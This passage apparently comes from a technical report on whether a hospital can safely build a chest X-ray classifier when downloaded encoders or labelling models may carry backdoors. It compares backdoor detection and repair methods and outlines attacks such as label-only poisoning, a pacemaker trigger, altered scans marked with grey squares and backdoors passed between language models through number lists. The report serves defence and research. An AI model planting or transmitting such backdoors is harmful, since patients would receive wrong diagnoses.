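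Repairs that rely on a ready-made set of clean data did much worse than T-Core. Zhang and colleagues poisoned a dataset of traffic sign images and gave each method about 3,900 correctly labeled images, a tenth of the original dataset. One method based on fine-tuning reduced accuracy from 81.8% to 21.9%, and the backdoor still worked 20.6% of the time. The last stage of T-Core kept accuracy at 78.7% and reduced the backdoor's success rate to 4.1%.

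T-Core doesn't need any labels that a person has checked, but step 2 assumes that most images in each class are clean and belong there. If one in ten of the hospital's 50,000 scans shows pneumonia, 4,000 of the 5,000 scans with the disease have a correct label, and the hospital's software has wrongly labelled 9,000 of the other 45,000 as "pneumonia". More than two-thirds of the scans labelled "pneumonia" therefore show no pneumonia, whereas T-Core was designed to deal with an attacker who has altered a minority of each class. It may well choose the mislabelled scans as the most typical examples of the disease.

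### Comparing encoders with each other

*The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) checks a suspect encoder against other encoders. Large encoders trained independently tend to represent the same images as similar. If the suspect encoder gives an image of a truck with a small patch the features of a dog, while two others give it the features of a truck, the mismatch suggests a backdoor.

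Different encoders describe images with different numbers, so Chen and colleagues train a network to translate them into a common form. If h is the translated output of the suspect encoder and h₁ to h_K are those of K trusted reference encoders, the network calculates

E = −α · (1/K) Σₖ cos(h, hₖ) − β.

The cosine measures similarity as in SimCLR, and α and β are learned constants. Training uses only unlabelled images, lowering E when all the features come from the same image and raising it when the suspect encoder's features come from a different one. A high E on a new image then suggests a trigger, because a triggered image produces a similar mismatch.

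A second version repairs the suspect encoder's features. During training, the program adds random noise to these features, and a network learns to restore them with the help of the reference encoders. In use, the network produces features that fit what the reference encoders detect, and the classifier uses those. The suspect encoder's weights don't change, so this repair has to run on every new image.

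Chen and colleagues tested the repair against seven attacks on self-supervised encoders, using DINOv2 and SigLIP2 as references. The repair reduced the average attack success rate from 99.18% to 3.43% and raised accuracy on triggered images from 0.6% to 66.5%. Accuracy on ordinary images rose slightly.

The defence depends on the references being clean. In a harder test with four references, a backdoor in one of them usually did no harm, but when that one was SigLIP2, the attack worked 25.7% of the time. When both SigLIP2 and DINOv2 had the backdoor, the attack worked 70.3% of the time, and accuracy on clean images fell to 4.3%.

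If the hospital has two encoders it trusts, it could use one of them. The Platonic Defense makes more sense if the suspect encoder is much better at the task, perhaps because its maker trained it on chest scans. But then the trusted encoders may miss faint shadows that the suspect encoder can detect, and the repair may remove those shadows from the features. Chen and colleagues used ordinary photographs, so their results don't show whether this would happen with chest scans.

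### Removing unknown backdoors along with known ones

A defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can still plant a backdoor of their own and remove it. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested whether this also removes other backdoors. They used six language models with 1 to 8 billion weights and up to eight backdoors each. Two of the backdoors made the model switch to French or German, two made its text positive or negative, two changed the text to capital or small letters, and two produced a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB".

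Bouger and colleagues then trained each model to ignore one of the triggers, using ordinary text that continued normally after the trigger. This took only 20 training steps. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case ones also suppressed the French one, but removing the "BOB" backdoor left the French one almost unchanged. The two fixed-sentence backdoors usually survived the removal of the others, with average attack success rates near 100%. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers had no effect, so the models weren't just forgetting the backdoors.

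Removing one backdoor tended to remove another when it changed the model's activations much as removing the second one directly would have. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rank correlation between this similarity and the success of removal was about 0.93. The effect also reached the French and German backdoors that the makers of the Gaperon model family had planted during pre-training.

This could be a cheap precaution. Planting the eight backdoors took 50 steps of about 4.2 million tokens each. Under the assumptions used for the training costs above, planting and removal together cost less than $30 in processor time for an 8-billion-weight model. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) pursues the same idea.

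However, all the triggers in Bouger and colleagues' experiments were sequences of three unusual words, and the models may partly have learned to ignore such sequences in general. An attacker might use a topic or a writing style as the trigger instead. A defender also can't tell whether an unknown backdoor would disappear with the others or survive, as the fixed sentences did.

### What the defender must already have

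The table compares what each method requires with what the hospital has.

| Method | What the defender needs | The hospital's position |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Clean images and a classifier with several classes | Has only two classes |
| DECREE | Unlabelled clean images and typical patch sizes for clean encoders | Has the images and could measure some public encoders |
| Weight statistics | Usually, similar models known to be clean or backdoored | Has none |
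| Activation tests | Examples with the trigger, or poisoned images that stand out | Doesn't know the trigger |
| Pruning | Clean images that cover every kind of case, and labels to measure the damage | Has 200 checked scans |
| Distillation | Many clean images, or a clean reference model | Has scans but may have no trusted model |
| Unlearning | The trigger, or a good reconstruction | Doesn't know the trigger |
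| T-Core | A training set in which most labels in each class are right | Probably not, if pneumonia is rare |
| Platonic Defense | Trusted encoders and unlabelled clean images | Has the images but may have no trusted encoder |
| Removing a dummy backdoor | A trigger similar enough to the attacker's | Can't know, and the tests covered only language models |

Poor labels hinder repairing an encoder more than testing it. DECREE can run on unlabelled scans, but most repairs involve a setting that trades accuracy for safety. The hospital needs correct labels to choose that setting. If a repair causes six more mistakes on the 200 checked scans, the true loss of accuracy could be three percentage points or zero.

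The hospital also can't measure the benefit without knowing the trigger. Reese and colleagues conclude that the problem of removing a backdoor completely without harming the model is still unsolved, and that defenders can't be certain a repaired model is clean. If DECREE flags an encoder, the hospital would do better to reject than repair it.

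## The case for using a third-party model only to label data

A hospital that can't be sure an encoder is clean can still use it without deploying it. The outside model, called the labeller or teacher, labels the 50,000 scans once. The hospital then trains a new network, called the student, on those labels, starting from random weights, and uses only the student to diagnose patients.

### From descriptions to a trained student

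Zero-shot labelling means using a model to classify inputs without giving it any examples of the task. With a model like CLIP, which matches images to written descriptions, the hospital would proceed as follows:

1. Write a description of each class, such as "a chest X-ray showing pneumonia" and "a chest X-ray showing healthy lungs".
2. Measure how similar each scan's features are to those of each description, and convert the similarities into probabilities. If the scaled similarities are 26 and 24, the probability of pneumonia is e²⁶ / (e²⁶ + e²⁴) = 0.88.
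3. Keep only the confident labels, say those above 90%, and treat the other scans as unlabelled.
4. Use the doctors' labels wherever they exist.
5. Train the student from random weights with a method that tolerates wrong labels.
6. Test the student on checked scans that played no part in training, and deploy it alone.

As with FixMatch, a high threshold doesn't guarantee accurate labels, so the hospital should test it. If 60 of 100 checked scans pass the threshold and 57 of those 60 are labeled correctly, the true accuracy of the confident labels could be anywhere from about 86% to 98%.

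The hospital already has labels that software extracted from the radiologists' reports. A labeller that uses the image will make different mistakes, so the hospital could treat the two as separate votes in a label model like Snorkel's.

### A model as a noisy annotator

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Vision-Language Models as Noisy Partial Annotators*, treated CLIP as an annotator that is often wrong. They had CLIP classify every training image several times, using differently worded descriptions, and kept all the labels as candidates. On CIFAR-100, images had 2.4 candidates on average, and the right label was not among the candidates for 21.5% of images.

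Wang and colleagues then trained two small networks in much the same way as DivideMix, using the losses to judge which images have the right label among their candidates. They used no human labels and mention no pre-trained weights for these networks.

The table compares the students with CLIP. Plain distillation trains a student to copy CLIP's probabilities.

| Images | CLIP | Plain distillation | DivideMix | Wang and colleagues |
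|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.0% | 87.7% | 93.8% | 94.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 56.8% | 66.0% | 71.0% |
| Facial expressions | 46.7% | 46.4% | 47.4% | 50.3% |
| Satellite images | 30.8% | 34.1% | 37.7% | 65.5% |
| Traffic signs | 25.6% | 27.0% | 32.7% | 41.2% |
| House numbers | 8.8% | 8.2% | 17.2% | 46.6% |

A student can be more accurate than its labeller by smoothing out scattered mistakes. If CLIP labels eight of ten similar photographs "truck" and two "ship", the student may learn that all ten are trucks. But if CLIP labels most of them "ship", the student will learn that they are ships. Wang and colleagues found CLIP's errors harder to handle than random ones because the training program easily treats them as confident, correct labels. On house numbers, CLIP classified almost every digit as 0. The student did better mainly because one of the descriptions produced the right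 label over a quarter of the time.

The method also needs many unlabelled images. On CIFAR-100, the student beat CLIP only with at least 20,000. A developer willing to deploy CLIP may do better with a few correct labels. Using 16 labels per class to adjust the descriptions that CLIP receives raised its accuracy on satellite images to 75.8%, ten points above the student's.

### Adding a few trusted labels

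Training on the doctors' labels where they exist and the labeller's everywhere else can be less accurate than ignoring the labeller. *Enhancing Semi-supervised Learning with Noisy Zero-shot Pseudolabels* (Chung and Chen, 2025) reports an example on CIFAR-100 with 400 correct labels. AdaMatch, a semi-supervised method similar to FixMatch, reached 84.0% accuracy without a labeller. Ordinary training on the same 400 labels, with a CLIP model's labels for all the other images, reached only 74.1%, because CLIP was wrong on 39% of the images.

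Chung and Chen instead put two classifiers on top of the student's encoder. One learns the real task, and the other learns to predict the labeller's output. The loss is

L = L_s + L_u + α · λ · L_p,

where L_s is the error on the correct labels, L_u is AdaMatch's loss on unlabelled images and L_p is the second classifier's error. The constant λ sets the weight of L_p, and α is either fixed at 1 or rises from 0 to 1 during training. The labeller therefore influences the student's features, but doesn't directly determine its answers. After training, the developer uses only the first classifier.

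This raised accuracy to 85.3% with 400 correct labels, and from 71.4% to 75.2% with 100. It also limited the damage from a labeller that was wrong 86% of the time on a set of everyday sounds. With 250 correct labels on that set, AdaMatch alone reached 61.8% accuracy, the two-classifier method 60.8%, and direct use of the labeller's labels 23.3%.

However, accuracy on a set of music recordings with poor outside labels ranged from 33.6% to 60.2% depending on the settings α and λ, so the hospital would need to use some of its checked scans to choose these settings. All of Chung and Chen's students also started from pre-trained weights, so a student that starts from random weights may benefit more or less than theirs did.

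### What the hospital still depends on

The finished system contains no third-party weights, loading scripts or adapters. The hospital can run the labeller on an isolated computer, copy out a table of 50,000 labels and delete the model. A doctor can check any label against its scan, but there is no similar check for individual weights. With two classes, the table holds at most 50,000 bits, or about 6 kilobytes, compared with about 350 megabytes for an encoder with 87 million weights.

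A hosted model can also label the data, because the method needs only the model's answers. Chung and Chen point out that a provider's updates can make results hard to reproduce, but the hospital can avoid this by keeping the labels. The hospital would still have to send its scans to the provider.

But the labeller controls nearly every label the student learns from, and methods for noisy labels can't correct its consistent mistakes. The labeller's maker could also cause such mistakes on purpose, and an attack called FLIP plants a backdoor by altering only the labels.

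### Subliminal learning

A teacher can also pass on traits through data that seem to have nothing to do with them. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Instruct a language model to love cats.
2. Have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
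3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, a teacher model passed its preference for owls to a student trained on its outputs when both came from the same base model, but not when they came from different ones, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model.

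Their theory explains why a shared starting point matters. Say the student has weights θ and the teacher has weights θ + δ, where δ is a small change that includes the love of cats. For a given input, let J be the table of how much each output changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, one step changes its weights by

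ηJᵀJδ,

where η is a small positive number. The product of this step with δ is η|Jδ|², which can't be negative. So the student never moves away from the teacher's change, even if the input is a list of numbers. If the student starts from unrelated weights, most of the difference in outputs has nothing to do with δ, and the argument fails.

Later experiments found exceptions. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many pairs of small language models and compared each student with control students that had learned from a teacher without the preference. When teacher and student were copies of the same Pythia model, 97% of the students were more likely than any control to name the animal, with a median increase of 35.3 percentage points among them. When the two models had different starting weights and were pre-trained on data in a different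 order, only 19% of students beat every control, with a median increase of 0.8 points among them. The largest increase was 61 points, so transfer between unrelated models is usually, but not always, weak. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) also found weak transfer between different base models.

Researchers disagree about what causes subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student need nearly the same internal structure, and cites earlier findings that shuffling the numbers destroys the effect. But when Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that were equally frequent, 40–92% of the effect remained in the Pythia models. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that in one setting, students from a different base model acquired the trait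 just as well. It attributes this to similarities in how models trained on similar text represent tokens.

The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher that loved wolves. The share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, but was 12.9% when they left out the standard opening instruction used in training. In their experiments, the effect depended on the rank of the LoRA adapter and disappeared with full fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues did find the effect with full fine-tuning, so full fine-tuning isn't a reliable defence.

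### What this means for a student trained from scratch

These results favour a student that starts from random weights. It shares no base model with the labeller and has none of the similarities that come from pre-training on similar text. It also receives a single label for each scan, which carries far less information than a list of numbers.

This is still an extrapolation, because the students in Tang and colleagues' experiments were all pre-trained language models. Subliminal learning also occurs in other kinds of models. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) studied it in a small classifier of handwritten digits, using images of random noise and three extra outputs unrelated to the digits.

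The hospital would lose much of this protection if it initialized the student from a downloaded base model to reduce the number of labels it needs. The labeller might be a fine-tuned version of the same base model under another name.

### Whether backdoors pass through the labels

A student that never sees the trigger is unlikely to learn the backdoor, as with the distillation of a suspect encoder. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (2022) applies this idea to suspect image classifiers, using only their predictions for clean images.

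*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models pass on backdoors in this way. The researchers trained teacher models to refuse any request containing a trigger, then trained student models on the teachers' answers to requests without one. Some students learned only from the text of the answers, and others from the probabilities the teacher gave to possible next tokens. When the trigger was added, the students trained on text refused 1.7% of requests on average, slightly less than the 2.2% for the base models without this training. The students trained on probabilities refused 20.5% on average, and 85.5% in the worst case.

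The hospital should therefore record only the labeller's final labels, not its probabilities, even though probabilities can help a student model learn. It can still use the probabilities to filter the labels before recording them.

Broader traits passed through text more easily. Mansurov and colleagues trained a teacher on science questions, then had it answer unrelated questions. A student trained on those answers improved from 50.0% to 57.3% on the science test, while a student of an ordinary teacher scored 49.2%. Distillation may therefore remove a rare trigger but keep a general tendency, such as missing faint shadows.

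A third-party model used only to label data can still pass a backdoor to the model trained on its labels. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a request contained a woman's name. A student from the same base model then learned from the teacher's probabilities on lists of numbers, which contained no names or French text. The student answered in French for 23.5% of requests with women's names and for none with men's names. Dubiński and colleagues also transferred this backdoor using only the numbers, without the probabilities, but that took 4.5 million lists and a different kind of teacher.

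Attackers can also choose a trigger that is common in the data. Mansurov and colleagues describe work by De Muri and colleagues, who built triggers from several ordinary words so that the words would appear often enough in the training data for students to learn the backdoor. For chest scans, the trigger could be a pacemaker. The labeller would mark every patient with a pacemaker as healthy, and the student would learn to do the same. A doctor could catch this by checking the labels on a few dozen of these scans.

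The student can acquire a backdoor even if the labeller has none. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (Ma, 2025) poisoned the images instead of the labeller. An attacker could take scans that show pneumonia, alter them slightly so that the labeller classifies them as healthy, and add a grey square to each. The student would then learn to classify scans with the square as healthy. This is easier with a public labeller, because the attacker can test the altered scans on their own copy. The hospital therefore also needs to know where its scans came from.

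### Using several labellers

A hospital could reduce its dependence on any one labeller by using three from different makers and taking a majority vote. If each is wrong on 20% of scans and their errors are independent, the vote is wrong on 10.4% of scans. If one labeller deliberately mislabels every scan with a pacemaker, the vote on those scans is wrong whenever either of the others makes a mistake, which is 36% of the time. That is much lower than the 100% error rate from using the malicious labeller alone, but still high enough to do harm.

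Keeping only unanimous labels gives more protection. All three labellers would agree on the wrong answer for 4% of the scans with a pacemaker and 0.8% of scans overall. But about 48% of all scans would have no label, and the hospital would have to send them to doctors or use them as unlabelled data.

Real labellers don't make independent errors. Kim and colleagues compared language models and found that they often share mistakes even when their makers and architectures differ. Three image models may likewise all miss the same faint shadows. Wang and colleagues used several descriptions with a single CLIP model, which helps with badly worded descriptions but not with a dishonest or faulty model. The hospital can estimate how much a second labeller would add by counting how often both labellers are wrong on the same checked scans.

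## How much accuracy is lost without third-party weights

In published comparisons, the effect of training without third-party weights ranges from a loss of more than 16 percentage points of accuracy to a gain. Developers can avoid much of the loss by pre-training on their own unlabelled data. The remaining loss depends on how many labels are wrong, how much the data differ from the base model's training data, how many unlabelled examples there are and what the task is.

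### How many labels are wrong

The most direct evidence on wrong labels comes from *Pre-Train To Gain*, a 2025 paper by Szczecina, Pellegrino and Fieguth at the University of Waterloo. They compared three starting points on CIFAR-10: random weights, weights pre-trained on ImageNet, and weights pre-trained with SimCLR for 100 passes over the unlabelled CIFAR-10 images. They changed a share of the labels to random wrong classes, then trained each network for ten passes on all the labels, including the wrong ones, without any method for handling label noise. The table shows average accuracy over five runs on correctly labelled test images.

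| Noise rate | Random weights | ImageNet weights | In-domain pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.3% | 89.4% | 88.6% |
| 20% | 80.4% | 87.3% | 86.5% |
| 40% | 73.0% | 81.9% | 82.8% |
| 60% | 59.5% | 74.0% | 77.5% |
| 80% | 27.3% | 33.7% | 57.2% |

Up to a noise rate of 40%, in-domain and ImageNet pre-training differ in accuracy by less than a point, which is within the variation between runs. Above that, in-domain pre-training is clearly better. Szczecina and colleagues attribute this to features that group images by class before training on labels begins, so the network relies less on the labels. After training with 60% wrong labels, the network with in-domain pre-training still grouped images of the same class more tightly than the one with ImageNet weights. With clean labels, the ImageNet network grouped them more tightly.

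The largest gains don't apply to the hospital. With ten classes and 80% uniform noise, the true label is still more than twice as common as any single wrong one, but with two classes, labels that are wrong half the time contain no information. At the hospital's 20% noise rate, the table suggests a tie.

In-domain pre-training also helped with human labeling errors. It raised accuracy from 72.7% to 78.7% on the hardest version of CIFAR-10N and from 43.9% to 47.6% on CIFAR-100N. These tests didn't include ImageNet weights. In-domain pre-training also made confident learning better at finding wrong labels.

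The short supervised training understates the accuracy that networks can reach from random weights. Szczecina and colleagues chose ten passes because networks began to overfit clean data at about that point, but networks with random weights took longer to reach their best accuracy. In the study that introduced CIFAR-10N, ordinary training on correct labels reached 92.9%, compared with 83.3% in the table. When Szczecina and colleagues extended training to 100 passes on CIFAR-100 with 60% wrong labels, the network with in-domain pre-training still did better and overfitted more slowly than the one without. They didn't report this test for ImageNet weights.

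The ImageNet runs may also have been at a disadvantage. The network had a smaller first layer than usual, to suit CIFAR's tiny images, and standard ImageNet weights don't fit such a layer. If the ImageNet runs used the same network, that layer couldn't have started from the standard weights.

Pre-training also doesn't replace a method that tolerates noise. DivideMix, starting from random weights, beat in-domain pre-training followed by ordinary training by about 14 points on the hardest version of CIFAR-10N and by more than 23 on CIFAR-100N. The set-ups differ, so these gaps are approximate. A developer can combine pre-training with a noise-tolerant method, as the earlier Contrast to Divide does by running DivideMix on a network that has first learned from the same images without labels.

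*Pre-Train To Gain* first appeared in 2025. Its September 2026 version is under review for AAAI 2027, so its newer experiments may not have passed peer review yet.

### How much the data differ from the base model's

General-purpose encoders learn mostly from photographs of everyday things, so their advantage should be smaller on other kinds of images. Szczecina and colleagues tested this on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images. They pre-trained a small vision transformer on EuroSAT with seven self-supervised methods and compared the results with Meta's published DINOv2 weights. One of the seven was DINOv2, the method used to train Meta's weights, so the comparison includes the same method with two different sources of images.

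| Starting point | Clean labels | 20% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 90.0% | 87.2% | 83.2% |
| Meta's DINOv2 weights, linear probe | 94.4% | 93.6% | 92.6% |
| Meta's DINOv2 weights, full fine-tuning | 96.8% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| In-domain pre-training, DINOv2 method | 96.1% | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| In-domain pre-training, best of seven methods | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.2% |

With clean labels, Meta's weights gave slightly higher accuracy than weights trained with the same method on EuroSAT alone. With 40% wrong labels, five of the seven in-domain encoders beat Meta's weights, whether those were used with a linear probe or full fine-tuning. The noise lowered accuracy by two points with the linear probe and four with full fine-tuning, so part of the difference at high noise rates comes from how the developer adapts the weights.

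The last row slightly overstates the accuracy of in-domain pre-training, because it is the best of seven attempts, chosen after the results were known. More seriously, the paper describes supervised training "on the test set". This may be an error for "training set". If it's literally true, the networks had already trained on the images used to measure their accuracy, and the figures don't show how well any of them would do on new ones.

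Galaxy images differ even more from everyday photographs. LeJEPA succeeded on Galaxy10, a collection of galaxy images in ten classes. Balestriero and LeCun compared encoders trained on Galaxy10 from random weights with small versions of DINOv2 and DINOv3. The table shows the accuracy of linear probes.

| Encoder | 1 label per class | 10 per class | 100 per class | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
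| LeJEPA, in-domain | 31.1% | 60.6% | 74.8% | 78.2% |
| DINOv2 | 27.7% | 47.7% | 62.5% | 67.6% |
| DINOv3 | 30.2% | 51.5% | 65.9% | 71.4% |

With ten labels per class, the in-domain encoder scored nine points higher than DINOv3. Full fine-tuning on all the labels reduced the lead to less than two points, because a developer with thousands of labels can adapt a general encoder to the domain. The LeJEPA row shows the best of four network designs.

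The result reverses on ordinary photographs. Balestriero and LeCun also compared five small in-domain encoders with a large pre-trained model, I-JEPA, on six collections. I-JEPA was less accurate than the best in-domain encoder on Galaxy10, with 62.9% against 77.3%, but more accurate on the other five. On CIFAR-100 it reached 86.9%, against 70.4%. I-JEPA has 630 million weights and the in-domain encoders have at most 27 million, so the gap reflects size as well as data. But a developer can download a large encoder as easily as a small one, and would struggle to train a large one on 50,000 images.

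In-house training isn't always better for unusual images. *Using Deep Learning Models Pretrained by Self-Supervised Learning for Protein Localization* (2026) found that encoders pre-trained on ImageNet did about as well on microscope pictures of proteins as one trained only on such pictures. *Adapting a Vision Foundation Model for Fracture Characterization in Acoustic Image Logs* (2026) used sound-based images of borehole walls, which look nothing like photographs. DINOv3, a pre-trained model, outlined fractures better after being adapted with 40 labelled images than the best model trained from scratch with 80. This advantage disappeared with the smallest training sets, so a pre-trained model doesn't necessarily help most when labels are scarcest.

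### How many unlabelled images the developer has

In-domain pre-training needs enough images. Szczecina and colleagues tried it on PASCAL VOC, where the network has to assign every pixel to an object or the background. With only about 1,500 training images, in-domain pre-training beat random weights, but ImageNet weights were much better than either. Starting from ImageNet weights and then pre-training on the 1,500 images for as few as ten passes gave the best result, but this still depends on third-party weights.

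Clothing1M, with its million product photographs, is at the other extreme. Szczecina and colleagues report that 20 passes of SimCLR were enough to outperform ImageNet weights on it. That would be strong evidence, but some of the reported details are inconsistent. The main text gives ten passes of supervised training, while the appendix gives 15. The appendix also lists 50 passes of pre-training rather than 20, and says that pre-training took about four hours and supervised training about ten. It's hard to see how both could have used all million images on the same hardware.

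The hospital's 50,000 scans lie between these extremes and match the size of CIFAR-10's training set. But there is no fixed minimum number of images. On 1,020 flower photographs, Balestriero and LeCun's best in-domain encoder came within four points of I-JEPA, while their worst was 22 points behind. With so few images, accuracy depends heavily on the choice of network, and a developer needs labels to make that choice reliably.

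Extra in-domain pre-training may add little to a strong base model. *Self-supervised Pretraining of Cell Segmentation Models* (2026) compared networks that outline cells in microscope images. In-domain pre-training raised the score on the main test set by about 7% over starting from random weights. When the network started from DINOv2 weights, the same pre-training helped only early in training.

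### When only a few images have labels

*Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, a 2025 study from Ohio State University, appears to show that unlabelled images are hardly worth using. Zhang, Mai and colleagues chose six tasks on which linear probes do poorly: recognising textures, scenes, types of land in satellite images and stages of eye disease, counting objects, and judging distances from a car. They tested each task with two different numbers of labels, from one to 80 per class, giving 12 settings. The table shows average accuracy. FixMatch and its successor SoftMatch use the unlabelled images as well as the labelled ones.

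| Starting weights and fine-tuning | Labelled images only | FixMatch | SoftMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, full | 47.4% | 43.7% | 46.3% |
| CLIP, LoRA | 55.7% | 53.7% | 59.7% |
| DINOv2, full | 43.5% | 38.3% | 40.1% |
| DINOv2, LoRA | 56.0% | 47.6% | 50.2% |

FixMatch was always worse than training on the labels alone, and SoftMatch was better only with CLIP and LoRA. Zhang and colleagues suspect that when training can change every weight, noisy pseudo-labels damage what the base model learned in pre-training. The comparison slightly favours the labels-only approach because they tried more settings for it and allowed it more passes over the data.

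However, every method in the study started from CLIP or DINOv2, so it doesn't measure training from scratch. It shows that common semi-supervised methods gain little from unlabelled images when the encoder has already learned from many millions of others. A hospital without third-party weights would use its unlabelled scans to train the encoder, and the study didn't test how well that would work.

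A better method also made unlabelled images more useful. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP and DINOv2 in two ways each, used the four models' votes as pseudo-labels, and trained a final model on them. With LoRA, this raised average accuracy to 60.5% for CLIP and 61.2% for DINOv2.

Third-party weights don't guarantee a useful classifier either. On the eye-disease task, LoRA fine-tuning on only the labeled images reached 35.4% accuracy with CLIP and 40.7% with DINOv2. Each of the five classes had 40 labels, for a total of 200, the same number the hospital has.

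### Chest X-rays and other medical images

*From pre-training to downstream performance* (Krones, 2026), an Oxford Internet Institute study of chest X-rays, is the closest match to the hospital's task. Krones pre-trained a small vision transformer for 1,000 passes on 100,000 X-rays from the NIH ChestX-ray collection, then fine-tuned it on about 75,000 labelled images from the same collection. The model was tested on that collection and on scans from other countries and hospitals. The table gives the probability that the model ranks a random scan with a finding above a random scan without it, averaged over five findings.

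| Starting point | NIH | Hanoi | San Juan, Spain | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.677 | 0.591 | 0.747 | 0.625 |
| ImageNet weights | 0.805 | 0.807 | 0.873 | 0.725 |
| In-domain pre-training | 0.818 | 0.888 | 0.902 | 0.736 |
| ImageNet weights, then in-domain pre-training | 0.822 | 0.907 | 0.904 | 0.741 |

In-domain pre-training beat ImageNet weights at every site, and adding ImageNet weights to it raised the scores by at most 0.02. This network therefore lost little accuracy without third-party weights, as long as it was pre-trained in-domain. Without any pre-training it lost much more, and its score on the NIH scans fell by 0.13. ResNet-50, an older type of network, lost only 0.03 on those scans when it started from random weights instead of ImageNet's, so a developer who can't pre-train may do better with it.

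The NIH column is flawed because a sample of 100,000 images from the collection must include at least 13,000 test images, though without their labels. The collection has only 112,120 images, and 25,596 of them are test images. This overlap can't explain the results at the other sites. Krones also pre-trained a network on X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, starting from random weights, and it scored the same 0.818 on the NIH scans.

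The pre-training images had to be very similar to the target images. Models pre-trained from random weights on retinal scans or chest CT scans scored slightly lower on the NIH test than models that started from ImageNet weights. An encoder pre-trained on other kinds of medical images is therefore not automatically better than a general one.

*DINOv2 for PET* (De Maeyer, Brackenier and colleagues, 2026) found a larger benefit when labels were scarce. PET scans show activity in the body, such as a tumour's uptake of a radioactive tracer, and look quite unlike photographs or X-rays. The paper compared an encoder trained on 16,776 PET images with Meta's DINOv2, which had learned from thousands of times as many general images. With a tenth of the labels, or fewer than 200 patients, the PET encoder was better at telling normal from abnormal scans by 0.055 on the same scale as above, but the difference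 disappeared when all the labels were used. The PET encoder was also better at outlining tumours in all 30 comparisons.

Most of the authors work for a company that develops software for such scans, and they don't state whether their encoder started from random weights. They also cite earlier work in which the general DINOv2 did very well on X-rays, so a hospital shouldn't expect the same advantage on chest scans. *Effective Feature Learning for 3D Medical Registration via Domain-Specialized DINO Pretraining* (2026) also found that medical pre-training worked better than DINOv2's general pre-training for aligning three-dimensional scans.

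### Text

The best comparison for text is older and uses small models. In *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora*, Krishna, Garg and colleagues (2022) pre-trained language models on only the task's own text and compared them with the same kinds of model pre-trained on Wikipedia and books. The task's own text gave better results on seven of ten datasets with a 14-million-weight ELECTRA model, and on five of ten with the larger RoBERTa.

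On AG News, accuracy was 91.8% from random weights, 93.7% after pre-training on the outside text and 94.3% after pre-training on the task's own text. The task's text is only 27 megabytes. The hospital's 50,000 reports would be about 30 megabytes, so a small model that sorts reports may not need outside weights.

The loss in accuracy depended on the type of task. On MNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, pre-training on the task's own text reached 78.4% and pre-training on the outside text reached 82.3%. For tasks such as answering questions about a passage, pre-training on the task's own text gave only about 40–80% of the improvement that the outside text did. These tasks probably require more general knowledge of language than a small collection of text can supply.

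Krishna and colleagues used all the labels and added no errors to them, so their results don't cover poor labels. Their outside models are also tiny by current standards, and a modern language model might beat in-house pre-training on more of the ten datasets. They also found that a model pre-trained on the task's own text and one pre-trained on outside text shared fewer errors than two models of the same kind. So even if a downloaded model is more accurate, a hospital could use an in-house model for a more independent second opinion.

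### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares the best methods with and without third-party weights on the same poor labels. Szczecina and colleagues vary the noise rate but leave out noise-tolerant training. Balestriero and LeCun vary the number of labels but don't add errors, and Zhang and colleagues never start from random weights. Krones uses chest X-rays, but compares in-house training with ImageNet weights rather than with a specialised X-ray encoder such as RAD-DINO, which a hospital would probably download.

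To settle the question for the hospital, researchers would need to compare two approaches on the same set of scans, about 50,000 with software labels and a few hundred with checked labels. One team would start from the best available third-party encoder, and the other from random weights, with pre-training on the scans alone. Both would use the same noise-tolerant methods, including linear probes and LoRA, and spend the same effort on tuning. The software labels would need to contain the patterned errors that such software makes in practice. Testing on scans from a second hospital would show whether either encoder fails on unfamiliar patients or machines.

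The test would also need far more than 200 checked scans. Suppose that only one of the two classifiers is right on 10% of scans. With 200 test scans, a difference in accuracy of up to about 4.5 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Detecting a difference of two points would take about 1,000 scans.

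## Whether a planted behaviour survives fine-tuning and inspection

A hospital that downloads an encoder usually trains it further. This fine-tuning removes backdoors planted by some older attacks, but newer attacks are designed with it in mind, and most of the tests and repairs that researchers have tried against them fail.

### Backdoors that fine-tuning erases

Fine-tuning on clean data can overwrite the weights that connect the trigger to the attacker's answer. To avoid this, a 2019 attack called Latent Backdoor plants its behaviour in layers that the attacker expects the developer to leave unchanged. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) reports that Latent Backdoor's success rate falls from 99% to 0% if the developer fine-tunes every layer. The paper also reports tests of Latent Backdoor and two other older attacks on a ResNet-50 that was then fine-tuned on aerial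 photographs in 45 classes. The attacks succeeded on 2%, 12% and 22% of triggered images, compared with about 2% for guessing.

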